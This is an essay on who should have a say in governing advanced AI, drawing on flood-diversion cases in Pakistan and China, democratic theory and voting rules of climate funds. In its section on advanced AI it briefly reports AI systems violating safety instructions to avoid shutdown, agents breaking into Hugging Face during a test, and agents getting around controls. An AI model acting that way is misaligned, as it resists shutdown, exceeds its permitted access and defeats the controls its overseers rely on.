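# Participation of affected publics and Global South countries in governing advanced AI

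## Shared hazards, their burdens and the parties involved

Participation in governing advanced AI means that people and countries outside the leading AI companies and the governments that host them take some part in decisions about the most capable AI systems. Much of the case for participation is that these systems may endanger people everywhere, and that measures against the danger would also burden people, some far more than others. Climate policymakers have dealt with this kind of problem for longer, and flood control is the simplest example of it.

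### Flooding villages to save a city

On 4 September 2022, engineers deliberately cut the embankment of Lake Manchar, in the Pakistani province of Sindh, because weeks of extreme monsoon rain had brought the lake close to overflowing. Officials hoped to spare about half a million people in the city of Sehwan and the town of Bhan Saeedabad, but villages with 150,000 inhabitants lay in the path of the released water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan’s hope as lake fills* (2022). Sindh's chief minister, Murad Ali Shah, made the decision although his own village was among those at risk.

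Nobody seems to have had a firm count of the people displaced or protected. Ali and Mandhro (2022), in *Manchhar breached to save Sehwan*, put the displaced at 125,000 and the protected at just over 300,000. The German broadcaster DW reported that the province's irrigation minister put the displaced at 100,000. If just over 300,000 were protected, that is fewer than two and a half people for each one displaced on the first estimate, and more than three on the minister's. The difference matters because the whole argument for the cut is that it helps more people than it hurts. The benefit was also uncertain, since the lake kept rising after the cut and Sehwan was still in danger days later.

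Accounts of how the villagers fared also conflict. The provincial information minister said the government helped them leave ahead of time. *Rescue operation underway around Manchhar lake* (Mandhro, 2022) reported three days after the cut that most had left without government support and that displaced families still had no tents, rations or medical help from the state.

A flood like this one is a *shared hazard*, a danger that threatens many parties at once and that no party can remove for itself alone. Sehwan could not get rid of the water without sending it to somebody else. A *burden* is a harm or loss that someone bears, and a shared hazard creates two kinds. The burden of the hazard is what the flood does, and in Pakistan that summer it killed more than 1,300 people and left millions homeless. The burden of the measures is what people lose through the steps others take against the flood,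 such as the houses and crops below the cut in the embankment. The two may look identical to a flooded farmer, but when an official chose where the water would go, the farmer can demand reasons and compensation from that official. The burden of the measures includes only the extra loss they caused, which is hard to establish afterwards because some of the villages might have flooded anyway if the lake had burst its banks.

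When reservoirs reach their limits, Chinese law allows authorities to channel floodwater into designated "flood storage areas", some of them populated. In the summer of 2023, Hebei, the province around Beijing, opened seven of its thirteen storage areas and evacuated 961,200 people from them, according to Inquirer News' *China floodwater diversions to populated areas unleash wave of online anger* (2023). The province's Communist Party secretary spoke of creating a "moat" for the capital. Social media users replied that Beijing should pay, and some wrote that residents had not known they lived in a storage area.

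Xinhua's *China allocates 1 bln yuan to support flood storage areas* (2023) reports that two central ministries set aside one billion yuan, about 140 million dollars, for losses in the storage areas of the wider river basin. China Daily later reported a first round of 1.19 billion yuan to residents of more than 700 Hebei villages, mostly for ruined crops. Divided among everyone Hebei moved out of the storage areas, that is roughly 1,240 yuan, or 170 dollars, each. Payments varied with losses, and more was to come for houses and machinery, so the average gives only a sense of scale.

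These were not one-off events. In September 2025, a deliberate breach saved the Pakistani city of Jalalpur Pirwala but submerged 138 villages, as Aaj News reported in *Southern Punjab reels under floods as 138 villages submerged* (2025).

### Climate adaptation and three kinds of justice

*Climate adaptation* covers measures that reduce harm from climate change, such as dikes, new building rules or the relocation of a settlement. Cutting emissions, which specialists call mitigation, limits how much the climate changes. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide anywhere slightly reduces warming for the whole planet, whereas a dike protects only the land behind it, so somebody has to decide which land to protect. Fünfgeld and Schmid (2020) argue in *Justice in climate change adaptation planning* that adaptation therefore creates advantages and disadvantages beyond those that come from the climate.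 A town that builds sea defences protects the owners of expensive seafront property. If it plans a retreat from the shore instead, those owners lose, and so may people whose sense of belonging is tied to the place.

The cut at Lake Manchar was more an emergency response than adaptation planning. Hebei's storage areas come closer to planning, because the authorities had designated them before the rain fell.

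Researchers who study such choices ask about fairness in three ways. *Distributive justice* concerns how protection and losses are shared. Fair shares need not be equal. Bray, Stephenson and Bond (2023) point out in *Just Adaptation*, a guide for New Zealand councils and communities, that a fair division has to take into account people's unequal exposure to harm at the outset. Fünfgeld and Schmid go further and borrow from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that the most vulnerable should benefit first. They observe that in practice, adaptation often serves people who were already fairly safe. For example, an official who protects the larger population or the more valuable buildings will choose the city over the villages nearly every time, and the same villages can lose again in the next flood.

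*Procedural justice* concerns who decides and how. Fünfgeld and Schmid say it requires that people affected by climate change or adaptation have a real opportunity to take part and the means to use it. They warn that participation without any power over the outcome can serve to manipulate the participants. They add that residents often help assess their town's vulnerability but seldom help set the plan's goals. How much participation is possible also depends on the time available. In Sindh, strong winds were driving water over the levees on Saturday night and engineers cut the bank on Sunday, which left little time for hearings. The authorities in Hebei did not have that excuse, and if the complaints on social media were accurate, they had not even told some residents what the law allowed on their land.

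*Recognition* concerns whose standing and whose knowledge count. Even a meeting open to all can go badly for people whom officials do not consider worth listening to, often for reasons that go back generations. Bray and colleagues mention sea walls that keep people from gathering seafood. A planner who has never heard of the practice, or does not take it seriously, will omit its loss from the calculations, and the distribution will look fairer than it is.

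A decision can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Shah's own village lay in the water's path, which is evidence that he did not spare his neighbours at the expense of strangers, but the other villages still had no say in the decision.

### Advanced AI

*Advanced AI* here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. These systems are very large computer programs that have learned patterns from huge quantities of text, images and code. They can hold a conversation, write software and work through problems in mathematics and science. Newer versions, called agents, can plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

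A few companies develop most advanced AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts from all regions of the world, reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in all other countries together 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. Firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when a system is fit for release.

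Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. The panel estimates that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. An AI supercomputer is a large cluster of specialised chips on which developers train and run their models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the largest one as of March 2025, which belonged to the company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost seven billion dollars, and it needed as much electricity as 250,000 households. Hardware costs for the leading machines had been doubling every year, so building one has probably become more expensive since. The estimates of national shares cover only publicly known clusters and count each one where it is located, which is not always where its users are. Neither limitation seems likely to change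 the general picture.

Some of the dangers are already present. The panel lists sexual deepfakes that mostly target women, cyberattacks by criminals using AI, and severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes. It fears greater harm as the systems improve. People with little expertise might use them for attacks that once took specialists, including biological attacks. Developers might also lose control of the systems, since nobody has a reliable method for keeping control over highly autonomous ones. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur outside the laboratory or with what consequences. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports that the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua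 Bengio, said when presenting the findings that there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

Events in 2026 made several developers more cautious. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, for the companies to coordinate on the speed of development, and for international cooperation. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed. Later that month, OpenAI paused training its latest models after its agents had got around further controls.

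Amodei proposed *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of advanced AI so that safeguards can catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Before these events, the United Nations panel had noted that leading developers were holding back some models that exceeded a risk threshold, and that the developers set those thresholds themselves, without outside verification.

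Advanced AI fits the definition of a shared hazard fairly well. A country that banned it would still be exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks from abroad. Both kinds of burden also apply. Bank customers who lose their savings in such an attack bear a burden of the hazard, while a hospital that waits longer for a useful diagnostic tool because developers have slowed down bears a burden of the measure. The comparison with floods is weaker on origin, because nobody decided that rain would fall on Sindh, whereas identifiable companies build advanced AI and expect to profit from it.

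### The Global South and the affected public

Arguments about who should take part in these decisions often concern two groups. The *Global South* consists of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. These countries differ widely in power and in what they want. China, for example, describes itself as a developing country but is home to some of the leading AI developers, so claims about countries without such companies do not apply to it. The *affected public* consists of the people whose lives a decision changes or puts at risk, whether or not they have a formal role in it. Philosophers disagree about how strongly a decision must affect someone to entitle them to a say in it.

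Global South governments do not always represent the affected publics in their own countries. During the 2022 floods, Pakistan's government appealed to other countries for help on behalf of all the victims. These included both the people of Sehwan and the villagers near Lake Manchar whose land officials in Sindh had flooded to save Sehwan. A poor country's government may have good reasons for such a choice, but its presence at an international meeting does not mean that its poorest citizens have been heard there.

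The same gap may exist in AI policy. Before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that a government's priorities are a poor guide to everyone else's, but it is weak evidence about the public. The ranking pools rich and poor governments, and the organisations that send written submissions to the United Nations are not representative of the world's population.

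Affected people live in rich countries too. The panel cites a fall in the relative employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. An American who loses work this way may have no influence over what AI companies do, even though the US government has more influence over AI than any other. Giving more countries a vote in an international body would not help that worker, and a public hearing in California would not help the government of Malawi.

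Bray and colleagues hold that adaptation cannot have fair outcomes unless the process is inclusive and transparent. It is much less clear whether something similar is true of advanced AI, because few people make the decisions, the technology changes quickly, and the people who might bear the burdens are spread over the whole world. Can affected publics and the countries of the Global South take part in decisions about advanced AI in a way that both reduces the danger and fairly shares the burdens of reducing it? If these two aims conflict, who should decide between them?

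## Who counts as affected

A group cannot vote on who belongs to it until someone has decided who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Most countries seldom face it, because wars, treaties and accidents of birth fixed their borders and citizenship long ago, but any danger that crosses borders raises it again. Theorists have proposed three main tests of who deserves a say: whether a decision affects people, whether it binds them, and how much they stand to gain or lose from it. Whether that say should be a hearing, a veto or something in between is a separate question.

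### Everyone a decision affects

The best-known answer comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that anyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Later writers call this the *all-affected principle* and often extend it to companies and other bodies. In *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), Fung and Gray attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity.

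The principle depends on four premises. The first is that people should have some control over what happens to them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, treats this as a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, since people without a say are subject to forces they can barely influence. The second is that decisions affect people outside the group that makes them, as climate change shows. The third is that a say in the decision is a suitable way to gain control. This is less obvious, because one vote among millions controls very little, and a right to compensation might protect a person better. The fourth is that a person's interests should not count for less because of where that person lives. Anyone who accepts all four has reason to give every affected person some say. Giving them an *equal* say requires a further premise, that the decision matters about equally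 to everyone, which is often false.

The harder problem is working out who is affected. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007) argues that the most natural reading of "affected", the people whom a decision actually affects, is circular, because who gets a vote depends on the result, which itself depends on who votes. If officials cut the embankment at Lake Manchar, they flood the villages, so the villagers should have had a vote. If officials leave it alone and it holds, the villagers stay dry and, on this reading, had nothing to vote about.

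One could instead include everyone whose life would differ between the available options, which brings in both the villages and the city of Sehwan. But somebody also chose those options, and each alternative would have affected other people. Engineers might have cut the bank elsewhere, or the province might have spent road money on better drainage years earlier. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Counting only people who will *probably* be affected does not solve the problem, because the probabilities also depend on who votes.

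Taken literally, this gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepted that as the ideal and looked for second-best arrangements, such as limits on what a smaller electorate may do to outsiders. Other theorists take the same result as proof that the principle is flawed. One way to narrow the principle is to restrict which interests count. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, observe that any complete version must say whether all interests qualify or only especially important ones. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* limits the claim to essential interests in self-development and self-determination, so someone overseas would have no claim to vote on a town library's opening hours. It also treats the principle as a standard for judging institutions rather than a design for them.

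Goodin's conclusion seems less strange for advanced AI than for the library. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) argue that because the technology affects everyone, its development should arguably be under democratic control.

### Nozick's rejected suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, yet nobody would suggest that the five of them vote on whom she marries. In another example, someone lends a bus to a group for a year. The group comes to rely on it, but this gives them no say over whether the owner takes it back. An AI company could similarly argue that its computers and models are its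 own to use, however much others depend on them.

A common reply is that the principle applies only to public decisions, as Dahl's wording suggests, and marriage is private. This reply doesn't settle whether a decision by an AI company is more like a marriage or a law. A column in South Africa's Daily Maverick describes the traditional view that companies make products, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and governments occasionally ban a poison. The columnist finds this view hard to apply to a company whose model can shape what millions of schoolchildren believe.

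Another reply is that the suitors' disappointment is real but is not the kind of interest that entitles anyone to power over another person's marriage. This seems right, but it concedes something to Nozick, because who gets a say then depends largely on a theory of what people owe one another and less on whether they are affected.

Nozick's own theory also limits how far the examples apply. He believed that people have strong rights against being killed or robbed. A bystander killed in an AI catastrophe had a right to their life, whereas the suitors had no right to what they lost. The bus example therefore fits a company that withdraws a popular chatbot, but not one that puts strangers' lives at risk. Even then, Nozick might have preferred a prohibition or compensation to a vote.

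### People under an authority

Under the *all-subjected principle*, people should have a say in a decision if it binds them, usually because a state can force them to obey it. The rationale is that authority must be justified to those who live under it. A Canadian exporter who loses money because of an American tariff is affected by American law but does not have to obey it at home, so under this principle the exporter has no claim to vote in American elections.

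Supporters of this principle disagree about whether it keeps electorates small. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that border guards use force against foreigners too, so a state has to justify its border policy to foreigners as well as citizens. David Miller replied that keeping someone out of one country leaves them other options and is not coercion in the relevant sense. He also thinks democracy needs a degree of trust and solidarity that the world's population as a whole lacks. Goodin pointed out in 2016 that states claim legal authority over many things done abroad, so this principle might also produce an almost worldwide electorate.

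Applied to AI, the principle can oddly give people a say in the restrictions on a dangerous system but not in the development of the system itself. A Californian company that trains such a system gives no orders to a farmer in Malawi, so the farmer has no claim to a say in what the company does. If governments then signed a treaty restricting these systems and Malawi enforced it, the farmer would be subject to the treaty and so have a claim to a say in the restrictions. A defender could answer that a company which might kill people has more power over them than most laws do. That is plausible, but the claim then depends on exposure to harm, and the principle differs little from a strict version of the all-affected principle.

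### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, rather than equal. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to their interests. On this view, equal votes suit national elections because citizens have roughly comparable stakes in who governs. People with no stake in a decision get no vote on it. Neither strong feelings nor expertise increases a person's stake, although experts may persuade others with good reasons. The point about expertise matters for AI, where developers know far more than anyone else.

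Their main argument is mathematical. Let I be a measure of how well a person's life goes under a given option, and let f be a function that rises ever more slowly as I increases, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a vote between options x and y, each person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winner is always the option with the higher total of f(I) across all voters, because the votes for x add up to the gains in f(I) from choosing x, and the votes against it add up to the losses.

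Suppose three city dwellers and two villagers vote on diverting a flood, and let f be the square root. Each city dweller's wellbeing is 9 with the diversion and 4 without it, so each of their votes weighs √9 − √4 = 1. Each villager's wellbeing falls from 4 to 0 if the water is diverted to the village, so each of their votes weighs 2. The villagers win by four to three. They would have lost with equal votes. They would also have lost if officials had added up gains and losses, because the city dwellers gain 15 units in total and the villagers lose 8. The result depends on the choice of f, which is a judgement about justice that no vote in this system has settled.

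Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that measuring stakes does not make a vote unnecessary, because one can often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. They admit that the principle is hard to apply exactly, since the weights must change with every pair of options, and they offer it as a guideline. It remains unsettled who measures the stakes, and whoever does so has considerable power over the outcome.

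### Five people

The table applies the three principles to two people in a flood and three people facing decisions about how quickly companies develop advanced AI.

| Person | All-affected | All-subjected | Proportional to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household in a flood-diversion zone | Has a say | Has a say | Has a large say |
| City dweller downstream | Has a say | Has a say | Depends on how likely and how bad the flood would be |
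| Kenyan data worker | Has a say | Has a say in Kenyan law, perhaps at work | Has a large say over the work, less over other matters |
| Farmer who never uses AI | Has a say if possible effects count | Has no say | Has as large a say as anyone if the danger is serious |
| Person not yet born | Disputed | Has no say yet | Has a say through trustees |

In the flood, nobody disputes that both people should have a say, only how much say each should have. By Ali and Mandhro's estimates, the cut at Lake Manchar protected about 2.4 people for each person it displaced, so the city would easily win an equal vote, however likely it was to flood without the cut. If votes were proportional to stakes, the villagers would win if they had, on average, more than 2.4 times as much at stake as the city's residents. They would therefore have won if the city's chance of flooding without the cut was below about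 42%, assuming that everyone stood to lose the same amount, that the villagers were certain to lose it, and that the cut would remove all danger to the city.

Data workers label images or text so that models can learn from them. According to *Us and artificial intelligence*, much of AI's hidden labour comes from women, migrants and digital workers in the Global South. A contractor in Nairobi may pass on instructions that a developer in San Francisco wrote, so the worker is subject to the developer's authority in practice, though seldom in law. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, writing about jobs in general, think it naive to say that anybody who dislikes the work can leave, because quitting is expensive and poverty pushes people into bad work.

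The principles differ most clearly in the case of the farmer. No AI company employs, governs or sells anything to the farmer, who may never be affected in any ordinary sense if no catastrophe occurs. Only a principle that counts possible effects includes the farmer early enough for participation to make a difference.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the all-affected principle. One well-known reason for this view is that large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore which people are born. Someone who owes their existence to a decision can hardly complain that it made them worse off. This reasoning may be sound, but it would also mean that a catastrophe preventing all future births wrongs none of the people who would have lived. Brighouse and Fleurbaey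 hold that future people's interests should count and that present voters as a whole should act as their trustees. However, those voters would also have their own interests.

### Equal risk, unequal costs

If AI might kill everyone, each person has a life at stake, and few people would want an official to rank those lives. A child has more years to lose than a pensioner, but hardly anyone proposes giving children's trustees extra votes for that reason. Giving people a say in proportion to their stake then has the same result as giving everyone an equal say. The losses from slowing AI down vary much more from person to person, which favours giving more weight to those who would lose most.

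A real decision about pacing AI development would involve both a shared reduction in risk and losses that vary from person to person. Suppose slowing down reduces everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by r and causes a given person a loss of c, measured on the same scale. That person's stake in the choice is the absolute value of r − c. When r is much larger than anyone's loss, all stakes are close to r, and each person should have about the same say. When r is small, the losses determine who has the larger stake.

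Suppose, with invented numbers, that the farmer loses nothing from slowing down, the data worker loses paid work, which is as bad for them as half a percentage point of risk, and a patient waiting for a new medicine loses the equivalent of five points. If slowing down reduces the risk by 20 points, all three favour it, with votes weighted 20, 19.5 and 15. If it reduces the risk by only one point, the farmer and the worker still favour it, with weights of 1 and 0.5, but the patient's vote against it has a weight of 4 and outweighs theirs combined.

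Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so weighting votes by how much each person is affected would turn that disagreement into a dispute about how much each person's vote should count. Brighouse and Fleurbaey face a similar problem with moral competence, and they would treat all adults above a low threshold equally because there is no publicly acceptable way to rank them. The same reasoning supports an equal say over how much catastrophic risk to accept. Weighting makes more sense for decisions about who pays for slowing down AI and who receives compensation, because losses such as lost wages or a delayed hospital system are easier to document.

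### The dispute over democratic control

People disagree partly about what "democratising AI" means. Companies often use it to mean cheap and easy access. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues recall that American parents in the 1950s could buy their children a toy laboratory containing uranium. The toy gave nobody any influence over nuclear policy. They want to reserve the word "democratising" for collective governance.

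*Position: The Right to AI* (2025) makes a claim on behalf of every individual and community affected by AI, and argues that people should own and manage data collectively because society produces it. The data argument bases people's claims on what they contributed, whether or not AI affects them. It supports data workers and anyone whose writing trained a model, but does little for a farmer who contributed nothing and might still die because of AI.

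In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes the strongest case against broad public participation. He objects to the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. One of his objections is that AI does not generally need this kind of legitimation. A government has to justify itself to the people it commands, but a firm that sells scheduling software commands nobody. This argument is close to the reasoning behind the all-subjected principle, and it is convincing for scheduling software but much weaker for systems that might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

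*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) argues that good results are not enough to make governance legitimate and that it must also meet at least a democratic minimum. For instance, a debate over whether a pause in AI development would work already assumes a purpose for the pause. If a few experts and executives chose that purpose, the public had no part in the most important decision.

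Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant because parliaments, courts and regulators already exist. Noorman and Swierstra (2023), in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, reply that AI influences the democratic processes meant to control it. A Kenyan or Malawian could reply more simply that the institutions that already regulate American companies are accountable to Americans.

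He is more convincing when he warns that participation uses up resources and so creates injustices of its own. People with free time and education tend to attend meetings more than people with two jobs. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same concern about resources and recommends indirect democratic oversight, but also suggests that AI could reduce the resources people need to deliberate and to contest decisions.

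Himmelreich's remaining objections are that a focus on participation in AI is morally short-sighted and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. The flood vote partly supports him, since a city majority can democratically choose to flood the same villages every time. But this is a reason to protect minorities as well as count votes, not to leave the villagers out. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

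Himmelreich also does not want to leave AI to the companies. He would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and he says the question is more how to democratise AI than whether to. In a country with capable regulators, these reforms may well achieve more than inviting the public into every design meeting, but they offer much less to people whose government has no authority over the companies concerned.

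### States as representatives

If everyone on Earth has a claim to a say, most people will have to exercise it through others, most obviously governments. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, distinguish two ways a body can gain the right to decide for others. People can authorise it directly, as European voters do when they elect the European Parliament, or a body they have authorised can delegate power to it, as elected governments do when they appoint members of the European Commission. AI companies have neither kind of authorisation and represent only themselves, even when they give sensible advice.

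By this standard, only a freely elected government can represent its people in negotiations about AI. But excluding undemocratic governments would give their citizens no say at all and leave China and its AI developers outside any agreement. An essay from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, argues that all political power must be traceable to the will of individuals, and proposes a global democratic layer that would complement states without replacing them.

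When each state has one vote, Tuvalu counts for as much as India, which has roughly 140,000 times as many people. *On the Weights of Nations* (Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, 2006) examines how much weight each country's vote should have. If everyone in a country wants the same thing, the country's total stake grows in proportion to its population, and the weight of its vote should too. If each person is equally likely to be on either side, independently of the others, most of their preferences cancel out. The typical margin between the two sides then grows only with the square root of the population, so India's vote should weigh about 370 times as much as Tuvalu's.

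States also need some power over the decision for their people's participation to matter. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) criticises writers on AI for asking what "we" should do, because the word hides the differences between states, international bodies and companies. Governments control markets and infrastructure, but a few firms decide what to build and when to release it.

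How well a government can represent its people depends on the issue. A catastrophe would kill ministers as well as farmers, so even an autocrat has some reason to speak for the whole population about that risk, although he might accept more of it in exchange for power. He has no such reason when slowing AI development would put data workers out of work but not affect his own circle, and an elected government may not either if the workers are few. People who would be harmed by a slowdown therefore need their own say on that issue, alongside their government's.

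## What counts as having a say: consultation, votes and vetoes

Suppose officials in Sindh had agreed that the villagers near Lake Manchar deserved a say in where the water went. They could have let the villagers attend the meeting, asked their opinion, let them vote, or promised not to cut the embankment without their consent. Governments call all of these participation, but the villagers' power would range from none, if they could only attend, to a veto that may leave a city's homes to flood.

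People who *attend* a meeting learn what will happen and perhaps why. In a *consultation* they also give their opinion, but somebody else decides. A *vote* gives them a counted share in the decision, though it gives little influence to a group that others always outnumber. A *veto* lets one party or a small group stop a decision for everybody.

*Consent* resembles a veto, but each party decides only for itself. Under most treaties, a state that refuses to join has no obligations, and the others can go ahead without it. Refusing spares the state the burden of the treaty's measures but not the hazard, and it leaves the others exposed to whatever that state goes on doing. If a project needs a particular community's consent, for example because it would use the community's land, refusing consent has the same effect as a veto.

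A *right to complain afterwards*, to a court or an ombudsman, comes too late to change the decision. It may still bring compensation, which may be enough for someone who has lost a field of rice but can't help someone who has drowned. Officials who expect to be held liable for their mistakes also have a reason to make fewer.

### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s, the United States government promised poor residents a role in several programmes meant to help them. Arnstein (1969), who had advised the federal housing department on citizen participation, was unimpressed by much of what she had seen. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, she sorted participation into eight levels by how much power residents had over the outcome.

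She did not count the two lowest rungs, *manipulation* and *therapy*, as participation. Officials who manipulate put residents on committees to win their support for existing plans. Those who practise therapy treat poor people's lack of power as a personal failing. For example, a hospital doctor in Pennsylvania told a father to take his seriously ill baby home and feed it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care classes and promised that someone would telephone the hospital's director, but it did not investigate the hospital.

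Arnstein called the next three rungs, *informing*, *consultation* and *placation*, tokenism, because residents can hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act. In Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives objected to a plan that put four small playgrounds in the white half of a neighbourhood and two in the black half. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs, and the residents endorsed the plan. Federal observers thought the same money could have paid for a fairer split. Placation goes slightly further by giving a few poor people seats on a board where others hold the majority.

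Residents have real power only on the top three rungs: *partnership*, *delegated power* and *citizen control*. Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages for money from Model Cities, a federal programme for poor districts, without consulting the residents. After they threatened protests, they obtained five of the 11 seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff. The city also agreed not to send any plan to the council until residents had reviewed it and both sides had settled their differences. In New Haven, Connecticut, residents held 11 of 21 seats, which Arnstein counted as delegated power. No Model Cities programme reached citizen control, because city councils kept the final decision.

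Only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the programme shared much power with residents, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the city to negotiate. Arnstein concluded that people with power rarely give it up without being asked.

She admitted that the ladder is a simplification. Neither officials nor poor residents are a single bloc, and she thought there might be 150 rungs in the real world. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, such as racism among officials and the difficulty of organising people who have learned to expect nothing.

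### Who takes part, how they talk and what authority they have

Fung (2006), a political scientist, considered the ladder obsolete as a tool of analysis. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, he objected that it treats more power for participants as always better, although a decision sometimes needs only advice from the public. He cites the philosopher John Dewey's observation that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. That is a good reason to consult the people a decision affects, but it does not mean they must make the decision themselves. Consulting villagers may be enough when officials plan an evacuation, because villagers know which local roads flood first, but it is much less adequate when officials choose whose land to flood.

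Fung describes any arrangement for participation along three dimensions. One is *who takes part*, which ranges from officials with specialist training to the whole public. Elected politicians, paid representatives of interest groups, committed volunteers, people chosen by lot and whoever turns up fall in between. People chosen by lot resemble the population more closely than those who attend meetings open to everyone.

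Another dimension is *how participants communicate and decide*. Many people at public meetings only listen. Some state their preferences, and a few meetings give people the time and information to develop those preferences. If the group has to decide, its members can bargain and vote, or give each other reasons and look for agreement. Often experts decide without the public.

The remaining dimension is *authority*. A meeting may do no more than educate its participants, or it may let them influence public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with officials or make the decision themselves.

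The dimensions distinguish cases that the ladder groups together. An opinion poll and a *citizens' assembly*, a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and deliberate, may both be purely advisory. Arnstein would put them on the same rung, although assembly members have had days to study the question. The 1,500 written submissions to the United Nations' dialogue on AI in Geneva were also advisory, but came from whoever chose to write, and nobody had to answer anyone else's arguments.

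Fung's scheme is better for comparing institutions. Its possible weakness is that organisers can work hard on the first two dimensions while hoping to avoid questions about authority.

### A test of tokenism

Two questions help to identify token participation in any format. Could the participants' view have changed the result? Can anyone trace whether it did?

Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials presented a finished grant proposal to a hostile crowd and asked for a show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The meeting fails on the first question because the officials had written the proposal without the residents and offered them no alternatives.

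In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same storekeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. Together they replaced the lessons with plans for new credit institutions. This was only consultation, the fourth rung of the ladder, but it meets both parts of the test because the plan changed and the reason is clear.

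The first question also applies to the list of options. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers mostly wanted playgrounds. Arnstein noted that nobody had told them free health insurance was a possibility, so they asked for something small they thought they might get. Their answers could affect how many playgrounds the city built, but not whether it considered insurance.

Organisers can make influence traceable by publishing the proposal as it was before and after consultation, the participants' recommendations, and their reason for rejecting any of them. An unchanged proposal doesn't prove tokenism, since participants may have liked the plan or lost a fair argument. Officials can also create the appearance of influence by leaving an obvious mistake in a draft for the public to correct. Some influence leaves no trace, because officials who know that a group can block a plan may drop it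 before making it public.

Even a formal vote can give its holder little influence, depending on how many seats each side has and how large a majority the rules require.

### Voting rules in five environmental funds

Rich and poor states have argued for decades over who controls the funds for shared environmental problems, and the founding documents of those funds record what they agreed. The funds' boards normally seek consensus, but the voting rules still matter because board members know what would happen if consensus failed.

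If a board has *n* members and requires a share *q* of the votes, a proposal needs *k* votes, where *k* is *q* × *n* rounded up to a whole number, and *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it. The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which is meant to help developing countries after climate disasters, has 26 board members and requires four-fifths of the votes. Four-fifths of 26 is 20.8, so a proposal needs 21 votes, and 26 − 21 + 1 = 6 members can block it. The figures in the table apply when every member is present and votes.

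| Body | Seats | Majority if consensus fails | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation Fund | 16, at least 10 for developing countries | Two-thirds | 11 | 6 |
| Green Climate Fund | 24, half for each group | Four-fifths | 20 | 5 |
| Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage | 26: 14 developing, 12 developed | Four-fifths | 21 | 6 |
| Global Environment Facility | 32: 16 developing, 14 developed, 2 from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions | 112 of 186 countries, with 60% of the money | 75 countries, or any that gave over 40% of the money |
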